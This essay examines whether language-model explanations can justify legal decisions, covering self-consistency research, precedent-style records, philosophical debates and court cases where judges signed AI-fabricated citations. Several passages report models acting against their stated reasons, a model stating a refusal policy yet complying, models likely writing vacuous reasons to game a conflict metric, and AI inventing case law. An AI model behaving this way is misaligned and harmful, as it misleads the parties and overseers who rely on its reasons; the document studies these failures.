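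Comparing a model's later decisions with its stated reason tests its self-consistency, which *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) defines as the extent to which a model's behaviour matches the reasoning in its explanations. The paper separates this from faithfulness, because a model can act consistently with its explanation while reaching its answers in some other way. Consistency may be enough for the second tenant, who wants to rely on the first tenant's decision.

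One shortcut is to put past decisions in the model's input and rely on it to follow them. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested this on requests that a model had to approve or refuse under written policies. In four of the seven models, storing the outcomes of very similar cases made the same outcome more likely in new decisions. When the researchers stored wrong outcomes, a DeepSeek model repeated the mistakes, and neither of the two instructions they tried removed the effect. Past cases without outcomes also influenced decisions in all six Claude and GPT models.

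The researchers chose requests that were close calls for DeepSeek, so the effects may be smaller in ordinary cases. But if a mistaken past outcome influences a model without being cited, the losing party cannot challenge it as they could a precedent that a court names. This is a good reason to run the comparison in a separate program, whether or not the model also sees its past decisions.

### Who chooses the factors?

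The procedure depends on the list of factors, which can hide a good deal of disagreement. Before the program compares anything, someone who turns *Donoghue* into factors has to choose whether the ginger beer counts as a drink or as a household article.

Some facts also don't fit the format. A factor must always favour the same side, but in the welfare-benefit experiment, living far from the hospital helped claimants visiting out-patients and hurt those visiting in-patients. The developer would have to replace distance with a combined factor such as "lives at a qualifying distance", and would need to know that part of the rule in advance to do so. Treating factors as either present or absent also loses information about degree, because a locked drawer and a guarded vault both count as "security measures".

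The list also determines which distinctions the program will accept. If it leaves out a relevant fact, two cases that differ will look identical, and the program will flag a conflict that isn't there. If it includes hundreds of minor facts, the model will nearly always find a new one to rely on. It probably makes sense to start with a short list and have a lawyer approve each addition when a flagged case seems to need one.

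Someone has to decide which factors are present in each case. If the model does this, it can avoid a conflict by missing a factor. A separate person or program should therefore identify the factors before the model decides the case. The model will still make mistakes when it turns its reasoning into a short list of factors.

### Reasons that are too broad or too narrow

Schauer points out that when a court gives a broad reason, it commits itself to results in future cases whose details it can't foresee. He thinks this helps explain why the law does not always demand reasons. A trial judge, for instance, usually responds to an objection with one word, "sustained" or "overruled". A court that explains itself briefly may be protecting its freedom to decide later cases, and not just being lazy.

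A language model has no such incentive to be careful, because ordinarily nothing happens if it later ignores the reason it gave. It can tell one tenant that landlords must always make an inventory and another that an inventory is merely helpful. A program that stores and compares these statements will find conflicts caused by the broad ones.

Judges overstate their reasons too. Sherwin's *Judges as Rulemakers* (2006) discusses Schauer's later argument that a vivid case distorts the rule a judge makes from it, because the judge treats its facts as more typical than they are. Sherwin largely agrees, and recommends that judges decide on narrow grounds and treat new rules as tentative until they have worked in a significant number of cases. She also thinks looking up earlier cases helps correct the distortion by reminding judges of other situations the rule will cover.

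A developer could follow the same advice by marking each new reason as provisional. A conflict with a provisional reason would prompt a review, while a conflict with a reason that had held up in many cases would block the decision until someone approved it. The developer could also show the model a few varied situations that its reason would settle and ask whether it still accepts the reason.

The opposite problem arises when a stated reason commits later decisions to almost nothing. In *Dillon v Legg* (1968), a mother saw a car kill her daughter but was in no danger herself. The California Supreme Court abandoned the rule that would have barred her claim for emotional shock, but refused to replace it with a new one. *Setting Precedents Without Making Norms?* (Stevens 2020) examines whether a court can set a precedent this way, without making clear which later cases it applies to.

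A model can do much the same by listing every favourable fact as part of its reason. In the trade secrets example, this reduces the number of situations the reason settles from 64 to 16. If a developer rewards the model for avoiding conflicts, the model will probably learn to write reasons like this. The developer should therefore report how many situations the reasons settle as well as how often they conflict, because a model can avoid every conflict by giving reasons that settle no situations.

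### When stored decisions conflict

Horty's models assume that the existing precedents are consistent, but real collections often aren't. Di Florio and colleagues give an example with two trade secrets cases:

| | Plaintiff's factors | Defendant's factors | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Case 1 | Security measures | Can take the product apart, told outsiders | Plaintiff |
| Case 2 | Security measures, deception | Can take the product apart | Defendant |
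| Case 3 | Security measures, deception | Can take the product apart, told outsiders | ? |

The plaintiff in Case 2 had a stronger case than the plaintiff in Case 1 but lost. Case 3 now cannot be decided consistently with both, because it is stronger for the plaintiff than Case 1, which the plaintiff won, and stronger for the defendant than Case 2, which the defendant won.

Common-law courts use dates and the hierarchy of courts to resolve such conflicts. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) adds both to the formal model. Suppose the English Court of Appeal decided Case 1, and the lower High Court later decided Case 2. The High Court's decision is *per incuriam*, meaning that it overlooked a binding precedent. It does not bind later courts, so the plaintiff wins Case 3. If the Supreme Court had decided Case 2 instead, it would have overruled Case 1, and the defendant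 would win.

Di Florio and colleagues also prove that when two opposite precedents both govern a new case, each already governed the other. The conflict therefore existed as soon as the later precedent entered the record. A program that checks each new decision as it arrives against the record of a model's earlier ones will catch all such conflicts before they affect anyone else.

When a model's decisions conflict, there needs to be a rule for which one prevails. A model's decisions have no hierarchy unless the developer creates one, for instance by ranking decisions that a person has reviewed above unreviewed ones. Letting the newest decision prevail would be a poor default, because the model could then escape any commitment by making a decision that contradicts it. Courts avoid this by limiting which courts can overrule which decisions.

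### How well models keep to what they say

The best evidence on this question is fairly encouraging. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of similar questions. In one task, a model decided whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. The researchers then found a second real patient in the same dataset who differed in at most two features, such as age or type of chest pain. Five other models predicted the first model's answer for the second patient, once without its explanation and once with it.

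If the explanation commits the model to anything, it should improve the predictions. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that it delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors were right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain would be 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger, so models seem to have information about themselves that other models lack.

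But between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. The smallest models did worst, while the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 models with reported figures ranged from about 6% to 9%. A casual user may tolerate that rate, but few people would rely for long on a court that departed from its stated reasons in one in fifteen similar cases.

One of these failures looks just like *Shelley*. In a hypothetical, a self-driving car could continue straight and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow "the principle of not taking active measures". When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did something similar.

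A stored record would handle this case well. If sex is not among the listed factors, the two dilemmas are identical but have opposite outcomes, so the program flags them. If sex is listed, the model can avoid the conflict only by explicitly giving the women's sex as its reason for sparing them.

But hidden prejudice does not seem to explain most of the failures. When the models predicted people's incomes, changing a person's education made a highly misleading explanation about 1.4 times as likely, while changing sex, race or age made almost no difference. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mainly struggle to describe how they use the most important facts, which is still a problem for anyone who relies on the description.

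General statements of policy may be less reliable than explanations of particular answers. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, how it handled requests that encouraged discrimination. Its stated policy was to refuse them, but in a separate conversation it agreed to write an argument for ignoring non-Western thinkers. Ordinary training usually scores each answer separately, so nothing forces a model's stated policy to match its behavior.

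The researchers trained the model on pairs of a stated rule and a response, rewarding it when the two agreed. When they trained it to change its rules to fit its behaviour, another model's score for predicting the trained model's refusals rose from 36% to 92%. When they instead trained it to change its behaviour to fit its rules, its failure rate on HarmBench, a test that uses harmful requests, fell from 15.0% to 0.5%, and it refused few additional harmless requests.

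Only the second direction resembles following precedent. In the first, the model changes its explanation to fit what it was going to do anyway, which helps an auditor but not someone relying on the original rule. Neither direction ensures that the rule is a good one. Pres and colleagues note that a model could describe its policy perfectly even if it refused requests only when they contained the word "bomb".

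Models also seem to depart from their stated principles more often when they have to act. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) calls this a judgment-action gap. To measure it, a researcher asks the model what someone else should do in a situation, then puts the model in the same situation and logs what it does. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) looks for a similar gap in healthcare by comparing models' judgements about whether patients are responsible for their behaviour and their illness with the models' decisions about who gets treatment. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI agents, concludes that the gap "widens sharply" once models act autonomously. A record of only what a model says would miss many broken commitments.

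### When the developer replaces the model

A new judge inherits the court's precedents because they belong to the court, not to the judge who wrote them. An earlier version of a language model makes decisions that do not bind a new version unless somebody keeps a record of them and applies it, even if the developer trained both versions on the same written principles.

Passing on the text of a principle is not enough. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) measured how consistently models applied the same written principles when choosing between two answers. The models first had to decide whether a principle was relevant, and then which answer it favoured:

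| | Agreement on whether the principle applies | Agreement on which answer it favours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model, run again | 87.0% | 80.5% |
| Different models | 82.8% | 72.2% |

Two different models disagreed about which answer a principle favoured in 27.8% of the cases where both thought it applied. Two runs of the same model disagreed in 19.5% of such cases, so replacing the model somewhat increased disagreement that already existed.

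This instability also affects the record. Sadhu and colleagues found that rewording a question could change a model's verdict, so a record built from single runs would store many reasons that the model would not have given on another run. The developer should run each case several times in different wordings, and store the reason only if both it and the decision stay the same. A case that fails this test probably needs a human decision anyway.

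Before releasing a new version, the developer can run it on all the stored cases and count how often it contradicts a recorded reason. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* gives another reason to run this check: the effect of showing a model its past cases varied even between models in the same family. Some contradictions will be improvements. The letting agency's old model may have given inventories too much weight, and the agency can retire that reason as the Supreme Court overrules a precedent. But it should do so openly and give a date, because some landlords will have started making inventories in response to the old decisions, and some tenants will have moved in expecting to benefit from them.

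## Deciding whether generated text can justify a decision

Suppose a model gives sound legal reasons for a decision and keeps to them in later cases. Some philosophers and lawyers think its text still can't justify the decision, because of the way a model produces text. Others think only the quality of the reasons matters.

### The Martian and the syntax monster

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, accepts that an AI might one day write exactly the opinion a good human judge would have written, but argues that courts still shouldn't let it decide cases.

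He begins with two imaginary judges. One, borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is a Martian who knows the laws of physics and the position of every particle. In a deterministic universe, it can calculate which ink marks a human judge would have put on the page. The other is a "syntax monster" that has analysed a vast body of writing. In its universe, patterns in existing texts determine all future texts, so it can predict the judge's opinion word for word from the documents the parties file.

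If each creature replaced the judges in its universe and ruled that Tom should pay Chris ten shillings, Tom might ask why. The Martian could say only that the particles were arranged so that a human court would have printed this result, and the monster only that certain characters tend to follow others. Neither answer would tell Tom why he *ought* to pay, which was his question. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably leave "with a chuckle", as he could if a human judge explained a ruling only by saying that judges are harsher before lunch.

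The argument has five steps:

1. A judge's decision should rest on something that at least tries to answer the question of what ought to happen.
2. Facts about physical causes or statistical patterns do not even try to answer that question.
3. The Martian and the monster decide on the basis of such facts alone.
4. So does every AI system that works by finding correlations in data, however accurate it becomes.
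5. Courts should therefore not let such systems decide cases.

The standard in step 1 is deliberately low. "There is a rule that people in Tom's position must pay" meets it, even if the rule is unjust and the judge applies it mechanically, and so does a tyrant's whim. The standard also applies only to some jobs. The monster could replace an economist who forecasts markets, because nobody expects the economist to say what ought to happen.

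Step 4 depends on Ebrahimi Afrouzi's view of what AI does. He argues that a program that flags hate speech is predicting which posts a human moderator would flag. Researchers have improved such programs by training them on people's judgements about whether a post breaks a rule, instead of whether it contains what the rule forbids. People are more lenient when they judge whether a post breaks a rule, so programs trained on these judgements predict moderators' decisions better. But on his account, a better prediction is not a reason for removing a post.

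His argument would be the same even if machines were conscious, understood language and had workings that people could inspect. It allows traffic lights, because the law requires drivers to stop and the light only tells them when. But it rules out existing software that decides payment orders for a judge to copy into a judgment.

Juries are a harder problem for his argument because they decide serious cases without giving reasons. He suggests that jurors only find facts, or that each juror has a private reason for voting. He isn't sure these replies work, and accepts that he may have to limit his argument to trials without juries.

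### How far the argument reaches

The monster's opinion matches the human judge's word for word, so the monster might write that Tom must pay because he signed a contract. That is a good answer to Tom's question. The opinion would not mention characters, because the story about characters answers a different question, which is how the monster produced the text.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi sees this and replies that the contract was not the basis of the monster's decision. That is true of the monster because he stipulates that it can only match patterns, but somebody has to show that it is true of a real system.

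The same problem seems to arise for human judges. A neuroscientist could describe Judge Tompkins's decision about the fox as a sequence of firing neurons. Post would learn nothing from that description about why he should lose, yet Tompkins still had reasons. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that the comparison mixes up two levels. The firing neurons correspond to electrical activity in a computer's circuits, while the computer's statistics correspond to the judge's conscious reasoning. He adds that human reasoning can't be reduced to brain activity, whereas an algorithm can be reduced to what happens in its circuits.

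Philosophers disagree about whether reasoning can be reduced in this way, and the reply is hard to reconcile with Ebrahimi Afrouzi's statement that he assumes nothing about how brains work. A bigger problem is that "statistics" may not be the highest level at which we can describe a trained model. Imagine that a benefits model refuses claimants whose capital exceeds £3,000, and thorough testing finds no other influence. The model learned to do this from correlations, but "it applies the capital limit" now describes its decisions as well as it would describe a clerk's. By Ebrahimi Afrouzi's own standard, a clerk who applies the limit mechanically has a good enough reason.

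He could answer that a thermostat also behaves as if it applied a rule, and nobody thinks it has reasons. That seems right. Unlike a thermostat, a clerk can defend the rule, hear an objection and admit a mistake.

Some models can do something similar. Suppose the letting agency's model decides for a tenant because the landlord made no inventory. When the landlord points out that the inventory is on page 12 of the file, the model withdraws its reason and reverses the decision. The monster would do this too if the human judge would have, so Ebrahimi Afrouzi can call the reversal just another prediction. But then the monster's decision depends on the inventory in the same way as the judge's. To distinguish them, Ebrahimi Afrouzi would have to find a difference that no new fact, question or counterargument could reveal. He says that such a difference exists but describes it only by repeating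 that the monster works by correlation.

Changing a decision in response to an argument is not always a good sign, however, because a good judge should yield only to sound objections. Researchers at Maynooth University and University College Dublin found that the quality of the legal arguments could sway every major model they tested as a judge, according to Scottish Legal News' *Study*. The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026) calls these AI judges "very persuadable".

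A developer could test for this by giving the model a sound objection in some cases and an equally polished but unsound one in others. If the model reversed itself in 90 of 100 cases after a sound objection and in 70 of 100 after an unsound one, most of its reversals would depend little on whether the objection was right.

### The best defence of Ebrahimi Afrouzi

His argument is stronger if it focuses on what the system is designed to get right. A program built to predict Spamann and Klöhn's judges would favour the remorseful general, and its developer would count this as a success, but a judge who noticed the pattern would have a reason to correct it. The program's outputs could match the judge's decisions in thousands of cases, but different standards would still determine what counts as a mistake for each.

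This matters most when the law allows either result. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that such cases may have no right answer in advance, and that the result is right partly because it came from a process that decides on reasons. A persuasive opinion written afterwards can't replace that process, since somebody could have written an equally persuasive one for the other side. Tom would therefore have a complaint even if he could find no fault in the opinion.

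This is a good argument against a system that picks the winner first and then looks for reasons. It is less convincing against all AI, because not every model is built to predict what judges will do. *Silicon Formalism* reports that repeated attempts to prompt GPT into deciding like professional judges failed. The paper suggests this happened because the model learned from textbooks and opinions that present an idealised picture of judges following the law, and because its developers added guardrails that favour the rule of law. If so, the model had learned what people say judges should do rather than what they do.

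Ebrahimi Afrouzi could call this a prediction of what people would regard as correct. But a law student also learns what lawyers regard as correct, and we don't conclude that the student can never act on a legal reason. His argument therefore supports requiring developers to show that their system's reasons affect its decisions. That is hard to show, but his argument doesn't establish that it's impossible.

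### Is a persuasive opinion enough?

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, thinks people should judge an AI by its output rather than its method. He proposes a test named after John Henry, the folk hero who raced a steam drill. A program and ten average human judges each write opinions in ten cases. Ten experts, such as retired judges, read the opinions without knowing who wrote them and say which ones persuade them. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average judge.

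A language model needs to match only the average judge, not the best, because it would replace the average judge. Volokh evaluates opinions by whether they persuade experts, because experts disagree about which decisions are correct but can each say whether an opinion convinced them. Fact-finding needs a different test, which uses cases where the test's organisers already know the truth.

He also describes how such a judge might work. For each possible result *r*, the program writes the most persuasive opinion it can, M(*r*). It then estimates how persuasive each opinion is, P(M(*r*)), and chooses the result whose opinion scores highest. If the best opinion for Chris scores 0.81 and the best one for Tom scores 0.80, Tom has to pay.

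Volokh says the program should give reasons that support its decision, not an account of why it reached the decision. He thinks human judges often can't give that account either. He answers the objection that the program isn't really following rules by imagining two machines. Judge Hal contains the rules of law and applies them, while Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against the precedents. Volokh would choose Robby if experts found that its opinions fit the law better.

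Toohey (2026), in *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*, describes a study in which sixteen professors answered 40 questions about contract law and then graded answers without knowing who had written them. The AI's answers won 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. Scottish Legal News' *Invitation to cheat* reports that the professors also flagged the AI's answers as misleading or harmful much less often than their colleagues' answers. The study is close to Volokh's test, although answering a question about contracts is easier than deciding a disputed case.

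In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a legal expert and two students were less impressed. They checked 323 answers from 15 models and judged 41.8% of the answers useful to a practising lawyer. Performance evidently depends a lot on the model, the task and the country.

The same study also casts doubt on having the program score its own opinions. An AI grader rated only 8.8% of the answers useful and missed about four in five of those the human team found useful. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports the opposite error. Models took a written exam for members of Poland's National Board of Appeal, and GPT-4o graded their answers. It praised their logic and use of legal provisions, while the human examiners found many legal and logical weaknesses. A program that decides cases by estimating persuasiveness would need a much better grader than either of these.

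Even with a perfect grader, Volokh's test could show that the program writes well without showing that it picked the right winner, because a reader who sees only one opinion may find it convincing whether it favours Chris or Tom. The organisers could partly fix this by giving the experts the best opinion for each side. They should also include pairs of cases that differ only in something irrelevant, such as a party's remorse, as in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment.

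### Reasons without a motive

In *Internet Policy Review*, Slosser and Olsen defend a similar position for government decisions. They respond to Sarid and Ben-Zvi (2023), who argued that administrative law requires an account of the considerations that actually motivated the decision-maker. On their view, we can ask an official what those considerations were, but a black-box AI has no motives to report.

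In *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* (2025), Slosser and Olsen reply that justifying a decision does not require a motive. An official's motives are hidden and may have nothing to do with what legally justifies the decision. The relevant reasons belong to the institution. If a benefits office refuses a claim because the claimant has too much capital, the justification does not depend on whether the official also disliked her. They think an AI can meet the same legal requirement if it can give reasons as good as a person's.

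This works well when the law dictates the result, as a fixed capital limit does. When the office has a choice, this has the same problem as Wellman's defence of judicial opinions. Each letter refusing a hardship waiver may be respectable even if the office's system grants the waivers mostly to people with certain surnames. Hardship is then not the office's reason in any useful sense, because neither its staff nor its software acted on it.

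So even if the reasons for a decision belong to the institution rather than the official, the explanation still has to be faithful, and someone has to check that the institution's decisions depend on the reasons it gives. Slosser and Olsen seem to accept something like this, since they want institutions robust enough to guard against persuasive but false explanations.

### What reasons are for

A good written justification may also fail to do other things that people expect from legal reasons. *The Case Against Explainability* identifies four purposes of giving reasons in law and asks whether the explanations that AI systems give to ordinary users can serve them:

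| Purpose | How a human's reasons serve it | Do AI explanations serve it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better decisions | Having to explain makes the decision-maker think more carefully | Hardly, because no human decision-maker feels the pressure |
| Due process | The person affected learns what to challenge | Poorly, because the output often isn't an explanation in the legal sense |
| Respect for human agency | Both people are treated as able to act on reasons | Doubtful |
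| Authority | People accept the decision more readily | Yes, very well |

The 2023 paper's first finding depends on how the system works. A model that writes its reasoning before it decides could decide better, though Katz and Zamir found that requiring reasons made little difference to the three models they tested. The paper's finding about due process depends on whether the stated reasons are the ones that led to the decision. A claimant who learns that the office thinks she has £4,000 can send a bank statement showing £2,000, but this wastes her time if her capital wasn't the real obstacle.

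The finding about authority is the most worrying. An explanation can make people accept a decision whether or not the explanation is true, and the paper warns that people and machines could use this to manipulate users. It concludes that a right to an explanation may sometimes do users more harm than good. This is also a problem for Volokh's test, because winning a contest in persuasion mainly shows that a program is good at the fourth purpose. His expert readers, such as retired judges, may resist manipulation, but most people who lose a case don't have that expertise.

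### Can AI do the reasoning?

Some critics think the trouble starts before anyone reads the explanation. Kerr and Mathen (2014), in *Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot*, imagine people discovering that the head of the US Supreme Court is a machine. In passages that Volokh quotes, they argue that following a rule requires a shared social history and a sense that the rule matters. Kerr later summed up his view by saying that "the process is the point of the exercise", according to Axios' *Can judging be automated?*

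A stricter version of this view treats the written reasons as part of the decision. A judge isn't allowed to reach a result that can't be justified in legal terms, so the need to give reasons shapes the decision from the start. On this view, whoever makes the decision must also justify it. If AI can't find facts, interpret rules or exercise discretion, it never makes a legal decision, and its text can't be the reasoning behind one.

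Whether AI has these abilities is a factual question, and the answer depends on the ability. The claim that AI can't grasp a rule's purpose now looks too strong. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports five experiments in which people and models judged whether somebody had broken a rule. At least some of the models responded to both the wording and the purpose of the rule, much as people did, including in scenarios written for the study. This suggests that those models can do more than match a rule's words, though it doesn't show that they understand rules in every sense.

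*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) argues that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers, and the Colombian and Polish results give some support to this view. But saying that models are not yet reliable enough is a much weaker claim than saying they cannot reason, and developers keep releasing stronger models.

The claim about discretion has better support, because GPT-4o did not weigh the war crimes appeal the way the professional judges did. It is less clear that this counts against the model, given how the judges used their discretion. These studies did not test how well an AI could question a nervous witness, which is part of fact-finding, because they gave the models written facts or questions.

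### Which disagreements can evidence settle?

*Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (Avery, 2026) separates "easy" problems, such as accuracy and transparency, from the "hard" problem of whether law made by AI can have the legitimacy of law made by people. The easy problems may be very difficult in practice, but we can at least imagine solving them.

Much of the disagreement described here is the easy kind, which experiments can resolve. They can show whether a model's decision depends on its stated reason, whether the model changes its decision only in response to sound objections, and whether a fluent explanation makes people accept bad decisions. Anyone who rejects AI judges because they can't apply a rule to a new case should be willing to change their mind if models turn out to do this well.

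The rest of the disagreement is about what a reason is. For Volokh, and for Slosser and Olsen, a reason is a consideration that supports the result, whoever supplies it. A language model can already supply some of these considerations. For Ebrahimi Afrouzi, a reason must also be the basis of the decision. The philosopher Robert Brandom holds a third view, that giving a reason means taking on commitments and repairing or withdrawing them when they conflict. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad uses this standard to ask whether Claude gives reasons or only writes text that looks like them. A model that forgets each conversation would have difficulty meeting the standard alone, but an agency that stores and enforces the model's reasons might meet it on the model's behalf.

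The choice between these definitions depends on how the text will be used and can't be settled by experiment. A lawyer who wants arguments for a brief needs only considerations that support the result. A tenant who has lost a deposit needs reasons that affected the decision, because correcting an argument that played no part in it would be useless. For decisions imposed on people, it therefore seems right to require that the stated reason made a difference to the decision. A developer can test this without settling whether the model is conscious or truly follows rules.

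Posner and Saran suggest letting AI resolve some low-stakes disputes in which rules apply mechanically, with human judges reviewing the results. Ebrahimi Afrouzi objects that a proper review would have to decide each case afresh, which would make the AI redundant, and that every loser would have grounds to ask for one. He also worries that busy judges would approve whatever the AI wrote. A court could run a trial to count how many losers appeal, and could test the reviewing judges with a set of cases that includes some deliberately wrong decisions with well-written reasons. If the judges approved most of the wrong decisions, their review would add little protection.

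## Establishing who answers for the reasons

A human judge who reviews an AI's draft also signs it, so the losing party has somebody to hold responsible. But a signature achieves little unless the court also publishes the reasons, so that the parties and outside critics can look for mistakes. The losing party must be able to challenge the reasons on appeal, as well as the result. And a judge who gives careless or dishonest reasons should face some consequence, even if it is only a public rebuke.

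A legal system can provide some of these without the others. For example, an arbitrator, a private decision-maker whom the parties agree to use, signs the award, but the award usually stays confidential and courts rarely correct it.

### The judicial duty to give reasons

Hendrickx (2024), in *The Judicial Duty to State Reasons in the Age of Automation*, describes the duty as requiring judges to give reasons whenever they rule in a case. In Europe, it is part of the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Hendrickx identifies its three aims as transparency, accountability and legitimacy.

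The European Court of Human Rights linked the duty to give reasons to the right to appeal in *Hadjianastassiou v Greece* (1992). A Greek military court had convicted an air force officer of disclosing military secrets. He had five days to appeal but did not receive the full judgment until after the deadline. The European court found a violation because judges must state their grounds clearly enough for a defendant to appeal effectively.

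In *García Ruiz v Spain* (1999), the same court held that the duty to give reasons does not require judges to answer every argument in detail, and that an appeal court may simply endorse the lower court's reasons. Judges can therefore already meet the duty with reasons someone else wrote, although when an appeal court does this, the author is another judge who also had to answer for them.

Some judges now get text from a chatbot. Hendrickx describes a Colombian judge who asked ChatGPT legal questions in 2023 while deciding whether an autistic child's family was entitled to healthcare benefits, and a Dutch court that used it in 2024 to help calculate damages. In a UNESCO survey covering more than 90 countries, 6% to 9% of judges reported using a chatbot for work daily or weekly. The share is probably higher now.

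### An account needs somebody to give it

In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, the law professor Frank Pasquale (2025) treats accountability as giving an account of how and why something happened. He argues that in many cases a human should have to work out that account in response to what the parties say. A good enough model could meet the duty to give reasons if the duty concerned only the text, but in Pasquale's view it also concerns who works out the reasons.

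He allows exceptions for simple decisions with low stakes. A driver filmed going through a red light does not need a long explanation of the fine, and a computer can issue fishing licences if anyone refused one can quickly reach a person.

Unemployment benefits are a harder case. Pasquale discusses Nevada's plan for a Google AI system to read hearing transcripts and evidence and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify a claim. A human referee would review the recommendation and sign the decision. The state hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A court that later hears the case cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's, so a factual mistake that the referee misses may be permanent.

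Pasquale's best legal support comes from an Australian case, *Tickner v Chapman*. A statute required a government minister to consider people's representations about land that Aboriginal women regarded as sacred. The minister relied on a summary. Justice Burchett held that he had to "apply his own mind to the issues" and could not simply accept other people's assessment of the material. Justice Kiefel added that a minister who reads only a summary is considering "someone else's view" of the representations.

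This argument is stronger than Pasquale's other objection, that a model only predicts words. The minister's summary came from people, so better AI would not have helped him. Nobody else could perform his obligation for him, however well they reasoned.

However, it applies less widely. The obligation came from a particular statute, and Pasquale notes that American law puts more emphasis on explaining a decision than on having considered the material. It is also unclear how much reading is enough. In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), an Australian court held that a minister had not properly considered two visa cases, partly because he had spent at most 43 minutes on them. The submissions ran to more than 700 pages, so he would have had to read about 16 pages a minute. A Nevada referee with five minutes might also be unable to consider the material properly.

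### When a judge signs invented cases

Three court decisions from 2026 show what happens when somebody checks the reasons and finds that parts of them are fictional.

In the South African case *FJL v TGO* (2026), an acting judge in Johannesburg decided a dispute between parents about their children's schooling, and one parent appealed. According to *The Changing Legal Landscape* (2026), a bulletin from the Law Society of South Africa, the appellant's lawyers found 11 discrepancies in the judgment, and a senior librarian confirmed them. Some of the cited cases did not exist. Others, according to City Lawyer Magazine, were cited with the wrong case numbers or did not contain the quoted words.

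The three appeal judges still upheld the result. Broughton (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that they considered the acting judge's eventual findings correct. In a separate judgment, Judge Ingrid Opperman called the errors consistent with AI "hallucinations" and referred the matter to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers. She did not find that the acting judge had used AI, because he had not yet had a chance to respond. The usual body for disciplining judges may have no power over acting ones.

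Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in schools and colleges. The appeal court found that his first order, from July 2025, named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, quoted four phrases that did not appear in the law, and cited statements from four people who may not exist (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*).

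Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version, which still cited a non-existent case. He also removed the original from public access and called its mistakes "clerical". The appeals court could read the original only because the state's lawyers had attached a copy to a later document. In a letter intended for a senator who had asked about AI, Wingate eventually explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on an early draft, which had gone onto the court's docket without the normal review.

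Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that one judge at the appeal hearing raised a question about faithfulness, asking whether the court could be confident that the invented citations had not swayed the decision. With a model, we could remove the citations and run it again, but nobody can rerun Judge Wingate's decision without them.

On 22 October 2026, the appeal court cancelled his later injunction and gave the case to another judge, citing both the fabrications and misreadings of Supreme Court precedent. It imposed no sanction on him and did not decide whether the law was constitutional. The state can enforce the law again while the case continues (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*), so the immediate burden fell on the teachers, students and others who had sued.

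The third decision concerned a commissioner at South Africa's labour arbitration body, who had let six former Post Office employees pursue claims for unfair dismissal. Broughton (2026), in a second article also titled *South Africa*, reports that the commissioner had relied on a judgment that did not exist. The Labour Court said he appeared to have used AI without checking it. However, it held his ruling void because the Post Office's insolvency protections barred the claims.

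In all three cases, an ordinary challenge exposed the false reasons, and the remedy depended mainly on whether the result was right. This is to be expected, because appeals protect the parties from a wrong result and only incidentally punish a judge for giving reasons that nobody had checked. To punish the judge, a legal system needs a disciplinary body with power over the person who signed.

Schlegel, in *Judges Using AI Wrongly Is Not Just a Problem*, explains why a judge's mistake can do more damage than a lawyer's. A court can strike out a lawyer's bad filing, and the harm usually ends with that case, but a judge's ruling can become a precedent. If nobody had checked the judgment in *FJL v TGO*, another court might have cited it, and a real case would then have supported the invented ones.

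### Three ways to divide the work

Courts and arbitration bodies have adopted different rules about who may write the reasons. The strictest rules bar AI from drafting them. The Quebec courts adopted guidelines to this effect in 2026, after a judgment cited invented cases.

A ban on AI drafting keeps the traditional arrangement, in which judges sign reasons that they or their human assistants wrote. It may also preserve variety in the law. An argument against AI drafting on the Canadian legal site Slaw is that a single algorithmic voice would make judges develop the common law in a narrower, more uniform way. Re (2024), in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, predicts nearly the opposite about style: that AI will make opinions easier to produce, more diverse and "zestier", but less deliberative. Either could happen, depending on whether judges accept a model's default style or ask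 for something livelier. The weakness of a ban is that it doesn't make AI drafting easier to detect, even though it clearly defines what counts as a breach.

South Africa seems to be heading towards AI assistance controlled by judges. Polity's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Judicial decision-making* (2026) describes Judge Opperman's view that judges should govern how courts develop, buy and use AI, so that independent judicial reasoning remains central. In October, however, Mawson reported in *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* (2026) that the judiciary had not finished its draft policy, although some judges were already using AI, including one who had asked ChatGPT to reconcile a set of car payments.

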